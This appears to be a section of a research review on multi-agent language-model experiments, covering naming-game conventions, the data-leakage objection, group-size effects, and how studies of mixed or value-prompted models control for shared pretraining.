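In 2025, two groups of researchers disagreed in print about whether language models playing the naming game had reached agreement by interacting or had reproduced something from their training data. In this game, players try to choose the same name as their partner, and no name is better than any other. Since there is no right answer to remember, the game seems like a good way to avoid the problem of shared pretraining.

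### How the game works

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, usually ran the game with 24 agents, all copies of one model. The "names" were letters of the alphabet. Each interaction had five steps:

1. A program picked two agents at random.
2. Each agent read the rules, a list of ten letters in random order, and a record of its last five interactions, including both players' choices and the points.
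3. Both agents chose a letter at the same time.
4. If the letters matched, each agent gained 100 points. If they differed, each lost 50.
5. Both agents added the result to their records, which dropped the oldest entry once they were full.

Every agent started with an empty record. The rules described a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and never mentioned a group. They therefore gave each agent an incentive to match its current partner, but no incentive for all 24 agents to use the same letter. People playing this kind of game in experiments also settle on a shared name.

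### What the groups did

Ashery and colleagues tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four reached a group-wide convention, and all except Llama 2, the least advanced, had one by round 15. Groups of 200 agents also converged, as did groups that chose from all 26 letters.

When the groups could choose any letter of the alphabet, they consistently settled on "A". This agreement was inherited, because single agents overwhelmingly chose "A" before they had any memory.

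The results for the letters Q and M are harder to explain. With an empty record, each of the four models chose the two letters about equally often. Yet groups settled on one of them much more often than the other. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and they looked for its source in the first few choices of Llama 3.1 70B:

| What the agent remembers | Chance of Q | Chance of M |
|---|---|---|
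| Nothing | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| Two matches on Q | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Two matches on M | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Played Q, then M, and failed to match both times | 45.1% | 54.9% |
| Played M, then Q, and failed to match both times | 15.2% | 84.8% |

The last two rows describe the same experience with the letters swapped. An agent that has failed with both letters returns to its first choice 84.8% of the time if that was M, but only 45.1% if it was Q. By the third interaction, agents choose M about 56% of the time overall. Their partners then see M more often, which makes M more likely to match in later rounds.

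The 10,000 samples in the first row are compatible with a true rate for M of anywhere from about 49.8% to 51.8%, so the model may have a small preference, which a group could amplify. But a fixed preference for M of one or two points could not produce a difference as large as the one between the last two rows.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a group gives up its convention by adding committed agents, which always play the other letter. Once there were enough of these, the whole group switched. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. That is a single agent in the group of 48 they used for Llama 3 70B, and a majority of 16 agents in a group of 24. Experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25%. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started with a consensus on Q switched to M even without any committed agents.

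### Two objections

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that these results may be much less interesting than they look. Their first objection is about memory. In the classical naming game, played by simple programs, each agent keeps a list of names and deletes all but the matched name after a successful match. Barrie and Törnberg say that the simulation code also contains this rule. If so, the rule itself makes further matches on the same name more likely, and it is trivial that a language model picks that name again.

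The objection would be serious if the rule, which deletes everything except the matching name, controlled what the language models read, but the published method describes a record that loses only its oldest entry. Ashery and colleagues also tested a memory containing a mismatch followed by a match, and the rule would have erased the mismatch. Oddly, their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) doesn't say this. It defends the rule as a standard part of the naming game, which is a weak defence because a standard rule can still make a result trivial.

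Even without the deletion rule, agents who repeat what works will not necessarily end up agreeing. After their first interaction, agents in the Llama 3.1 data kept their letter 99.4% of the time if it had matched and switched 97.3% of the time if it had not. Suppose they always kept a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, with only two letters to choose from. Two agents that matched would both keep their letter, and two that played Q and M would swap. The number of agents holding Q would never change, so a divided group would stay divided. Whether the group converges must therefore depend on how the agents respond to longer histories.

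The second objection is data leakage, which occurs when a model's training data already contains the result that researchers are testing for. Social scientists have written a great deal about coordination games, and much of it is presumably in the models' training data. The agents may recognise the situation and reproduce the known result. "Observationally equivalent" in the title means that the choices would look the same whether the agents had developed a convention or were repeating what their training data contained about conventions.

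Barrie and Törnberg tested whether 14 models recognise the game. They showed each model the rules ten times and asked whether the setup resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 classified the answers, and the researchers checked its classifications. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. They less often predicted that the whole game would converge, though many did.

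The questions were rather leading. One invited the model to name a theory, and another assumed that the game converges. A model may also recognise a game when asked about it but not use that knowledge when playing. But Barrie and Törnberg claim only that the original experiment can't rule out that the models used it.

### What can recognition explain?

In their reply, Ashery and colleagues point out that the strategy the models recommend would prevent a group-wide convention. GPT-4.1 had predicted that two rational players would "lock in" their first successful choice. If 24 agents begin in 12 pairs and choose Q or M by tossing a coin, about six pairs will match. If exactly six do, the chance that they all match on the same letter is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. In the other 97% of cases, some agents are locked into Q and others into M, so the group never agrees.

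This is a good argument against the idea that agents simply carry out the textbook strategy. It is weaker against the looser idea that models have a habit of repeating what works and switching when it stops working. That habit could produce a convention, and models could have learned it from the same texts.

Ashery and colleagues also asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against one person or a whole population. The models always answered one person. The prompt implies this, so the answers mainly show that the models took the prompt literally. But they also make it less likely that the models were acting out a known result about populations. They don't rule out inheritance, because a habit the models share can lead a group to agree even if each model treats the game as having one opponent.

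The experiment with committed minorities also shows that the agents were responding to what they saw. A few stubborn agents changed the outcome, which they could not have done if the others were following a script that led to a predetermined letter. But the experiment rules out little beyond a fixed script, because a sensible player who knows about coordination games would also switch after enough mismatches.

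The spontaneous switch in Llama 3.1 is the best evidence in the reply. Every agent in these groups had five successes with Q in its memory, and most models can state that the best move after a success is to repeat it. The groups abandoned Q anyway, so knowledge of the best move did not determine what these agents did. The switch may begin because agents depart from Q more often than from M. In the table, an agent tries M 1.1% of the time after two matches on Q, but tries Q only 0.1% of the time after two matches on M.

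However, the same result is evidence that the model favoured M all along. A model that recognises a coordination game can infer that it should match its partner, but not which letter to choose. A prior for one letter can determine the choice even if the model doesn't recognise the game. Ashery and colleagues are right that no text about conventions predicts a win for M over Q, and that different models favour different letters. These points count against recognition as the explanation, but not against inheritance, because each model acquired its preference for a particular letter in training.

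The preference for "A" is a prior in the simplest sense because it appears in an agent's first choice. The preference for "M" appears only once the agent has a history, so it is part of the agent's update rule.

### Is the outcome fixed before the agents meet?

The same researchers later made this point much clearer, though they described it differently. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had agents choose between two words with social meaning, such as "her" and "his". They used 11 word pairs and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

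When two agents each choose one of two words, there are four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five interactions has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. Flint and colleagues showed a model each memory and recorded its probability of choosing each word. They then used this table to simulate whole groups without running the model again, and the simulations closely matched groups of real agents.

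Everything the simulated groups did therefore followed from measurements of one model with no live partner. An agent's first choice often failed to predict the result, but the full table of responses contained what was needed. Flint and colleagues found three ways in which groups departed from the first choices of their members:

- They amplified a preference, so a word that single agents slightly favoured won nearly every time.
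- They developed a preference when single agents had none.
- They reversed a preference. Single Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

The simple programs in the classical naming game do only the first of these. The reversals also address the worry about the Q and M data most clearly, because a group can't reverse a preference just by amplifying it.

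Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the chance of settling on "African" was 60% in groups of three, 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100 and effectively 100% in groups of 1,000. A few lucky matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out as groups grow, leaving the asymmetries in the model's responses to decide it. The outcome became certain at sizes ranging from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

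Forming and recalling a convention overlap here. The agents form the convention, since it appears only when they interact and no agent could have reported it beforehand. But in a large enough group, the model's update rule determines which convention wins before the first interaction. In a cross-value study, an outcome can therefore depend entirely on communication and still mostly reflect properties the models already had.

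Flint and colleagues say that individual agents' preferences may come from regularities in the pretraining data, but that post-training and prompt wording probably contribute too, and that they could not separate these sources. They also argue that the collective bias can't be reduced to these preferences. That is true if "preference" means a first choice, but less so if it includes the other 1,364 entries in the table.

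### Groups of a thousand

In the naming game, agents see only their own partners' choices. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), each agent saw the choices of everyone else in its group. Half of the group began with one opinion, such as "k", and half with another, such as "z". At each step, a randomly selected agent read a list of the other agents and their current opinions, then chose which opinion to support. It had no memory of earlier steps and got no reward for agreeing.

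In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The researchers explain this with the curve from the first section of this reference. They removed most of the bias $h$ by randomly swapping the names of the two options at every step. Only $\beta$ is left, which they call the majority force, and the curve simplifies to

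$$P(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta m}}.$$

Suppose 60% of a group holds the first option, so that $m = 0.2$. With $\beta = 1$, an agent chooses that option about 60% of the time, so the majority doesn't grow. With $\beta = 3.5$, an agent chooses it 80% of the time, and the majority grows quickly.

A group can reach complete agreement in a reasonable time only if $\beta$ exceeds roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of agents. This threshold is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models $\beta$ also falls as the group grows, so each model has a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that size to be about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they examined. Direct evidence at that size is thin, because the average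 time to agreement for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run.

Flint and colleagues found that larger groups were more certain to pick one particular word, while these larger groups often failed to agree. The two results are compatible because reading a list of a thousand opinions is a very different task for an agent from remembering its last five partners.

### What does a common law show?

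De Marzo told the news site ScienceAlert that every model his team tested, across three families, follows the same mathematical law with only one number changing. The preprint reports one exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities. The shared law may not be evidence that the GPT, Claude and Llama families inherited one update rule from the same internet text, though it is easy to read it that way.

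The shape of the curve can't support that conclusion. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others, so the formula can describe systems that have had no training. In it, the log odds rise linearly with the size of the majority. Many responses would look roughly like this if they rise smoothly from 0 to 1 and treat the two options alike, which swapping the names ensures on average.

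Besides the shape, nearly all the models share a tendency to follow a majority without being asked. Shared training could well explain this, since people conform too and wrote most of the training text. But the strength of the tendency varies as much within a developer's models as between developers. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo were at opposite extremes in groups of 50, as were two versions of Claude 3. A common corpus evidently doesn't determine $\beta$, and to find out how much it contributes, researchers would have to measure $\beta$ in base models, and ideally in models trained on quite different text.

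The law also depends on the options being meaningless. When De Marzo and colleagues used "yes" and "no" instead of "k" and "z", the models strongly preferred "yes", and swapping the names no longer removed the bias. Agents did not reliably join even a unanimous group, presumably because they resisted whenever its opinion was called "no". Value questions are more like "yes" and "no" than "k" and "z", because a need model and a merit model both start with views about equal shares. A curve measured on meaningless letters may therefore not describe how these models yield to a majority.

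### When the known answer no longer pays

One way to test for recall is to change the payoffs of a famous experiment so that the published result becomes a bad choice. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with 12 open-weight models and several games.

The clearest results come from the ultimatum game. One player offers a responder a share of 100 points, and normally neither gets anything if the responder refuses. People often refuse offers below about a third. In the altered version, the responder received 40 points for refusing, so it should have refused any offer below 40. Bin Tareaf presented a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50, so every model faced the same decisions.

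Only one of the 12 models, R1-Distill, put the boundary in the right place, and it was the only one trained specifically for reasoning. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although refusing would have earned it more. Its boundary was close to the human one, which looks a lot like recall. Qwen3-8B accepted all 540 offers across both versions, even taking 10 points when it could have had 40, so it followed neither the payoffs nor the human pattern. A model that fails to respond to new payoffs is therefore not necessarily repeating a known result.

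Ashery and colleagues had anticipated a problem with this game. In informal tests in 2024, most models responded that they based their choices on the existing literature. That was one reason the researchers preferred the naming game, where the literature doesn't specify which name should win.

Bin Tareaf ran the naming game as well, with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five interactions. Ten of the 12 models usually formed a convention. At first, every agent saw the names in the same order. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own order and repeated the experiment with eight models. Seven still converged every time, but took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth converged in only two of three runs. The shared order had been doing part of the work that looked like coordination. (Ashery and colleagues had already randomised the order for each agent, so their results don't have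 this flaw.)

Even with separate orders, the groups converged two to 28 times faster than the classical programs. Bin Tareaf attributes this to a shared prior over the names. That is plausible, but agents that respond more sharply to their memories would also converge faster. Counting each model's first choices with an empty memory would help separate the two explanations.

### People bring knowledge to experiments too

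Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that studies of people have a version of the same problem. They cite research suggesting that economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcomes that game theory predicts. They also cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who argued that social science changes the practices it describes because people learn its concepts and act on them. Perhaps prior knowledge shouldn't disqualify language models as subjects if it doesn't disqualify students.

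The parallel holds up to a point. All human subjects come from some culture, and two strangers who both say "heads" when asked to match each other are relying on something they learned before they met, yet researchers still call it coordination. It is also unclear how much the students learned from economics, since people who already think that way may be more likely to study it.

In a group of 24 people, each person has read different books. A few may have taken a course in game theory, but the others can pull the group in other directions. All 24 copies of one model have the same knowledge and quirks, so these don't average out. Running the experiment 40 times gives a precise estimate of what that model does, but the sample still contains only one model. Researchers can also ask people what they have studied and recruit others who haven't studied game theory. They can seldom do either with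 commercial language models, because developers disclose little about their training data, and much of it probably overlaps between models.

People may also change their understanding of the game as they play. In an earlier experiment, several human players said they had guessed that their partner had changed during the game. Ashery and colleagues asked the models about their partners only at the start, using a description that mentions a single opponent. They say that how models update their view of the game still needs study.

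The human comparison is weak evidence against recall. If the models were reproducing published findings about people, we would expect committed minorities to succeed once they reached around 25% of the group, but the thresholds ranged from 2% to 67%. The evidence is weak because an agent that sees only its last few interactions could hardly aim for a group-wide threshold. But the mismatch does show that knowing the literature doesn't make a group of models behave like the people in it.

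### Copies of one model

All of these experiments used groups of identical models, so they bear on cross-value studies only by analogy. Identical models certainly share an origin, so when they agree, the only question is what the interaction added. A need model and a merit model from different companies share an origin only in part, and to an unknown extent. Identical models also have no opposed values to reconcile. An asymmetry like the one between Q and M may be harmless when the choice of letter has no consequences, but a similar asymmetry between "share equally" and "share unequally" could decide the result of a cross-value study.

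The naming game by Minegishi and colleagues comes closer, because it mixed different models in one group. Its prompt also left out the points and any mention of agreement. Within a family, the most capable model's label usually won. When the researchers mixed three models of similar size, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, not far from an even split. Two of the three come from the same developer, so this is a small test of how models from different companies interact. The results still suggest that if a larger need model persuades a smaller merit model, the difference in size could be the reason.

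The results for "her" and "his" show why mixed groups deserve more study. The four models had nearly identical first preferences between these words, yet groups of QwQ-32B or of Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or of Llama 3.1 settled on "his". A researcher who checked only the models' first answers would have missed this difference. Flint and colleagues did not test mixed groups, so nobody knows which word one would choose.

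## What have studies of models with different values or different makers found, and do they control for inheritance?

Six studies from 2026 cover parts of a cross-value study, but in none of them did researchers train models towards different values and then let them interact. Some researchers changed what the agents wanted by changing the prompt. Others put different developers' models together, or compared them on the same task, without changing their values. To judge how well each study separates interaction from inheritance, we need to know four things:

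- whether the researchers changed the models' values by training or only by prompt
- whether the base models differed
- whether there was a no-interaction control, identical to the experiment except that the models never communicated
- what the unit of replication was, meaning what the researchers repeated independently (a message, a conversation or a pair of models, for example)

### Values given by prompt

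In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated community of 25 agents, all running on GPT-4o. Each agent used up about one unit of resources a day and died if it ran out. Agents earned resources by working in one of three factories, which became more efficient as workers joined but split their output evenly among them. Agents could also send messages, give resources away or attack each other. A successful attack killed the victim and transferred its resources to the attacker.

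The researchers strengthened or removed one value at a time by adding a few sentences to the agents' prompts. They took ten values, including benevolence, power and tradition, from a list psychologists use to compare cultures. The population collapsed quickly when every agent rejected benevolence or security, stayed low when every agent valued power, and boomed briefly when agents rejected tradition.

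The first of these results is less surprising given the prompt, which instructs agents to focus on their own advantage and disregard the well-being of others, so much of what followed may be instruction-following. But not every result follows directly from the prompts. In another experiment, only half of the agents received a value prompt, and Zhang and colleagues estimated how many agents the population could lose from its stable level before it tended to collapse. The estimate was about 19 without any value prompts, about 5 when half of the agents rejected benevolence, and about 11 when half rejected power, although the prompt to reject power calls for equality and mutual respect.

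Zhang and colleagues used questionnaires to check that the prompts worked. These are the scores on one of them, which runs from 1 to 6:

| Value | No value prompt | Told to hold the value | Told to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.48 | 5.93 | 1.21 |
| Tradition | 3.69 | 5.89 | 1.11 |
| Power | 3.19 | 5.97 | 1.11 |

GPT-4o already claimed to be highly benevolent, so telling it to value benevolence barely changed its answers, while telling it to reject benevolence changed them greatly. A prompt that asks for something the model already favours is a weak treatment. A need model created with such a prompt might be hard to distinguish from GPT-4o with no value prompt.

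In most of these runs, every agent had the same value, so there was no conflict of values. When only some agents received a prompt, the others had the model's default values rather than opposed ones. Some results changed abruptly with the share of prompted agents. For instance, the average population was nearly twice as large when every agent valued benevolence as when 75% did. But each of these figures comes from three runs that began with 15 agents, so chance could account for part of the difference.

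Zhang and colleagues repeated their main experiments with a model from the French company Mistral and found similar patterns, which they count as evidence that the results are robust. The repetition shows that the results aren't peculiar to GPT-4o, but it can't rule out inheritance, because two models that learned from many of the same stories about selfish communities might well act out the same prompt in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that their prompts produce temporary biases, and that their findings don't extend to values a model acquires in training.

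Researchers can also give agents opposed interests by promising them different rewards. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation*, placed 36 copies of a model in a network where each saw only its neighbours' choices. The copies had to agree unanimously on red or blue within 50 rounds, or none would earn anything. Half were promised £0.20 for red and £0.15 for blue, and the other half the reverse.

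Six open models reached agreement in 7.6% of 2,160 games, while ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached it in 71% of 180. People have succeeded in 18% to 95% of comparable games, depending on the conditions. Jones and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's success largely to the fact that it gave up its preferred colour more easily and followed the majority of its neighbours more consistently.

These habits are part of an update rule that all 36 agents shared because they were copies. The conflict was also mild, since an agent lost £0.05 by accepting the other colour but £0.15 by blocking agreement on it, so each agent did better by giving way. A merit model that accepts equal shares gives up the outcome it was trained to favour, and its value objective may not reward it for agreeing. The high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT would compromise as readily over values.

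### Does mixing developers make groups more varied?

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) put seven models from four developers in a group chat and asked them to plan a project, usually a food delivery app. The prompt gave each model a nickname and a list of the other agents, but no role. The study produced 13,786 messages over 208 runs across all conditions. Two judge models from other developers labelled each message for five kinds of behaviour, including taking the lead, agreeing and giving technical detail. A label counted only if both judges applied it.

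A model's profile is the list of how often it showed each behaviour. El Kandoussi compared profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two models show the behaviours in the same proportions. With just two behaviours, suppose that one model leads in 40% of its messages and agrees in 10%, while another does the opposite. Their similarity is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.4}{0.4^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{0.08}{0.17} \approx 0.47.$$

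The average similarity was 0.56 in the mixed groups and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B. The copies scored below 1 probably because their answers were sampled at random and each came at a different point in the conversation. The gap between the mixed groups and the copies is far larger than chance would explain, so the models evidently behaved differently within the same conversation.

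The comparison has two weaknesses, though. All the uniform groups used the same model, and copies of a different model might have been less alike. The mixed groups also had an eighth agent, which the uniform groups lacked. It was a DeepSeek model that the hosting service had withdrawn, and it posted an error notice on every turn, so the two kinds of group differed in more than their models.

The differences between models also depended heavily on the prompt. When El Kandoussi replaced the neutral nicknames with the models' real names, similarity in mixed groups rose from 0.56 to 0.77. All the models gave more technical detail, and they took the lead and agreed less often. With no system prompt, similarity reached 0.89, slightly higher than among the Llama copies. A researcher who introduces the need model and the merit model by their real names might therefore make them more alike before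 they have discussed anything.

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured how varied groups' output is in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Three agents discussed a research topic and wrote a proposal, and the researchers repeated this many times for each topic. They rated each set of proposals with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different ideas the set contains. For fifty proposals, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 50 if they are entirely unrelated.

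In some groups, all three agents ran on DeepSeek-V3. In others, one agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, one on GPT-4o and one on Claude Sonnet 4. The agents' prompts also gave them different roles:

| Roles | DeepSeek-V3 only | Three developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Senior experts from different fields | 2.20 | 2.94 |
| A leader and two collaborators | 2.29 | 2.62 |
| Three first-year PhD students | 2.76 | 2.64 |

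Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Chen and colleagues conclude that mixing models restores variety to groups that seniority or hierarchy had made uniform, but doesn't help student groups, which are already varied. Their second experiment, which covered 20 topics instead of 5, contradicts the conclusion about students. The mixed student groups scored 3.40 against 2.76 for DeepSeek-V3, and scored higher on 19 of the 20 topics.

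Unequal numbers of discussions may explain some of this contradiction. The first experiment used 25 discussions per topic for the mixed groups but 50 for the others, and a smaller sample of proposals gets a lower Vendi score on average. Mixing may therefore have helped more than the table shows in all three rows. The five topics may also have been unusual.

It is harder to tell whether the variety came from mixing models or from the individual models used. Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o might have produced more varied proposals than DeepSeek-V3 even in groups of their own, but these comparisons don't include such groups. The baselines are also uncertain. One comparison implies a score of 1.66 for DeepSeek-V3 groups with no assigned roles, but the score is 3.09 in two other experiments in the same paper. The mixed student groups score higher than both figures, but by very different margins. Kong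 and colleagues also mixed models from three developers and found no reliable gain in variety, though they had only three runs.

### Do different models clash more than copies?

Mazes give a clearer measure of success than project plans, because a route either reaches the goal or it doesn't. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave two agents maps of the same maze, each with about half the squares hidden. Together the maps showed everything. The agents had to agree on every move, but could describe the maze in any way they liked. If the shortest route has $a$ steps and the pair stops $b$ steps from the goal, their score is

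$$\frac{a-b}{a}.$$

A pair that stops two steps short of the end of an eight-step route scores 0.75.

The researchers tested 32 models in pairs of copies, and nearly all did worse than when one model worked alone with both maps. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave positions as row and column without stating the order, and the second used column and row. Copies with the same training can evidently know the same conventions and still pick different ones.

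Davidson and colleagues also paired selected models from different developers. The table shows the scores for three of them, with the model that spoke first on the left:

| Spoke first | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With Claude Sonnet 4 | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Claude Sonnet 4 did worst with a copy of itself and best with Gemini. We would expect the opposite if a common origin always helped models cooperate. Order also mattered, since Claude and Gemini scored 0.86 when Gemini opened and 0.68 when Claude did.

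Davidson and colleagues saw the same effect with two OpenAI models. The pair scored 0.77 when the stronger model, o3, opened and 0.62 when the weaker one, GPT-4.1-mini, did. In one example where GPT-4.1-mini opened, o3 imitated its step-by-step approach, although o3 began by describing the whole map when paired with a copy of itself. If the need model always speaks first, a researcher could mistake the effect of speaking first for the influence of its values.

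Davidson and colleagues suggest that models may work better with members of their own family, citing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash but gained nothing from working with GPT-4.1. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash is also a better collaborator than GPT-4.1, judging by how each did with its own copy. GPT-4.1-mini also scored higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.58 and 0.47 in the two orders) than with GPT-4.1 from its own family (0.50 and 0.42), though the margins of error overlap. The partner's skill may therefore explain why Flash-Lite did better with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

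The evidence on disagreement bears more directly on inheritance. Davidson and colleagues labelled a sample of conversations for disputes about facts, such as whether a square was a wall, and about strategy or the meaning of terms. After they adjusted for the models' strength and other factors, the odds of any dispute between copies of the same model were 0.60 times the odds between different models. If different models had disputes in half of their conversations, copies would have them in about 38%.

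So we can expect two different models to clash more than two copies of one model, even if they share a goal and nobody has changed their values. If a study compares a need model and a merit model with two copies of either one, more frequent disputes in the mixed pair could come from the difference between the base models. Fewer disputes don't necessarily mean better cooperation. Agents that make the same mistake may not argue about it, and one of Grok 3 Mini's strengths was that it challenged its partners' wrong moves.

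### The same instructions, very different behaviour

Models from different developers can behave very differently even when they are told to cooperate and lose nothing by doing so. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model complete tasks over 20 rounds. Each task required four pieces of information, which other agents often held. Agents could request and send pieces without penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. The researchers instructed all the agents to maximise the group's total revenue.

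The researchers compared each model with a simple program that asked for everything it needed and sent everything others asked for. This program completed an average of 204 tasks, and the table gives each model's result as a percentage of that number. In one variation, the system requested every missing piece automatically, so the result depended mainly on whether agents shared. In another, the system answered every request automatically, so the result depended on whether agents could ask for the right pieces and submit the finished tasks.

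| Model | Developer | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
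| o3 | OpenAI | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | OpenAI | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Developers presumably trained these models on much the same kind of web text, yet their results in the normal game range from 5.8% to 78.9%, so common pretraining doesn't make models interchangeable. Lack of ability can't explain all of the difference, since o3 reached 94.9% when the system did the sharing for it. General capability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots, correlated only weakly with success (0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

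OpenAI's four models have the four lowest of the eight results with automatic requests, which would happen by chance only once in 70 times if the developer made no difference. This might suggest that each developer builds a level of cooperativeness into its models. But it is easy to find some pattern after looking at eight results, so this one would need testing on other models. Models from the same developer also differed a great deal in the normal game, where o3-mini completed about three times as many tasks as o3.

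The result for o3-mini suggests that these models do not simply withhold information. It answered 94.6% of requests in the normal game but did much worse when the requests were automatic. The automatic system asked every agent that held a missing piece, in every round, so o3-mini may have been reacting to the large number of requests. Yadav and colleagues also found that a small payment for sharing made the less cooperative models share more. Researchers evidently cannot assume that a model will be as willing to help in one version of a game as in another.

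These differences can mislead a cross-value study just as shared pretraining can. If a researcher built the need model on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the merit model on o3, the merit model might share less information about the irrigation canal than the need model. The researcher could attribute this to valuing merit, but o3 also shared very little when its only instruction was to help the group.

### What did the control conditions rule out?

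None of the six studies measured how much different models would have agreed without any contact. Several had a similar control condition, but each of those controls measured something else.

In 21 of the 208 runs, El Kandoussi had a model work alone. Only 4.2% of messages in these runs showed any of the five behaviours, compared with 64.3% in the mixed groups, and four of the behaviours disappeared. El Kandoussi concludes that the models' profiles arise from interaction and are not defaults the models already had.

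The first part of this conclusion is partly true by definition, since a model with nobody to talk to can't agree with anyone or lead them. The drop in technical detail from 39% of messages to 4% is more informative, because technical detail needs no partner. Being in a group seems to have changed what the models wrote. But testing models alone can't reveal an inherited update rule, so the models could still have brought different habits of dealing with partners to the group.

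Davidson and colleagues had each model solve the divided maze alone with both maps, which shows whether failures come from poor navigation or poor collaboration. This test suits their question, but it doesn't show how often two models would have proposed the same move independently, which we would need to know to measure inherited agreement.

Jones and colleagues had a condition without messages, but the agents could still see their neighbours' colours and respond in the next round. When ChatGPT reached agreement in this condition, it therefore still did so through interaction. Zhang and colleagues compared their communities with others that had no value prompts. This isolates the effect of the prompts, but the agents interacted in both cases. Chen and colleagues compared mixed groups with DeepSeek-V3 groups, not with the same three models writing separately.

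Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates come closer to what a cross-value study needs, because one version shows the models' verdicts before any contact. But the researchers did not alter the values that developers had given the models, so any difference in values came with every other difference between the models.

### How many independent observations were there?

El Kandoussi's judges labelled 13,786 messages, and Davidson and colleagues collected tens of thousands of transcripts. But how well their findings generalize to other models depends on how many different models and combinations they tested.

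Suppose we want to know how much opposed values reduce agreement on average. The true effect varies between pairs of base models with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and results for the same pair vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If a researcher tests $K$ independently chosen pairs $n$ times each, the variance of the average result is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Kn}.$$

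Let $\tau$ be 10 percentage points and $\sigma$ be 20. With a single pair and 100 runs, the standard error is $\sqrt{100 + 4} \approx 10.2$ points. Increasing the runs to 1,000 reduces it only to 10.0, because the extra runs add no data on other pairs. Ten pairs with ten runs each would give $\sqrt{10 + 4} \approx 3.7$ points from the same 100 runs. Pairs of models that share pretraining are not fully independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

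Most of the studies have many runs and few models. El Kandoussi's 21 baseline runs all used the same seven models, so they give a good estimate for that group but little evidence about other models. Chen and colleagues treated each topic as one observation, which is reasonable for generalising to new topics, but they tested only one combination of models from three developers. Zhang and colleagues usually had three runs per condition with one base model, and Yadav and colleagues had five runs for each of eight models.

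Davidson and colleagues dealt with the problem best. When they estimated how often copies of the same model had disputes and how often different models did, they resampled whole pairs of models instead of individual conversations. Their uncertainty estimates therefore reflect how much pairs differ, though they chose the pairs themselves from popular providers.

The table applies the four questions to the six studies and the earlier debates:

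| Study | How values differed | Base models within a group | No-interaction control | Unit of replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | By prompt | The same | No | Simulated community, usually 3 per condition |
| Jones and colleagues | Not altered; payoffs differed | The same | No, neighbours' choices stayed visible | Game, 30 per condition |
| El Kandoussi | Not altered | Seven models, four developers | Partial, each model ran alone | Conversation, 21 in most main conditions |
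| Chen and colleagues | Not altered; roles differed | Three models, three developers | None for mixed groups | Topic, 5 or 20 |
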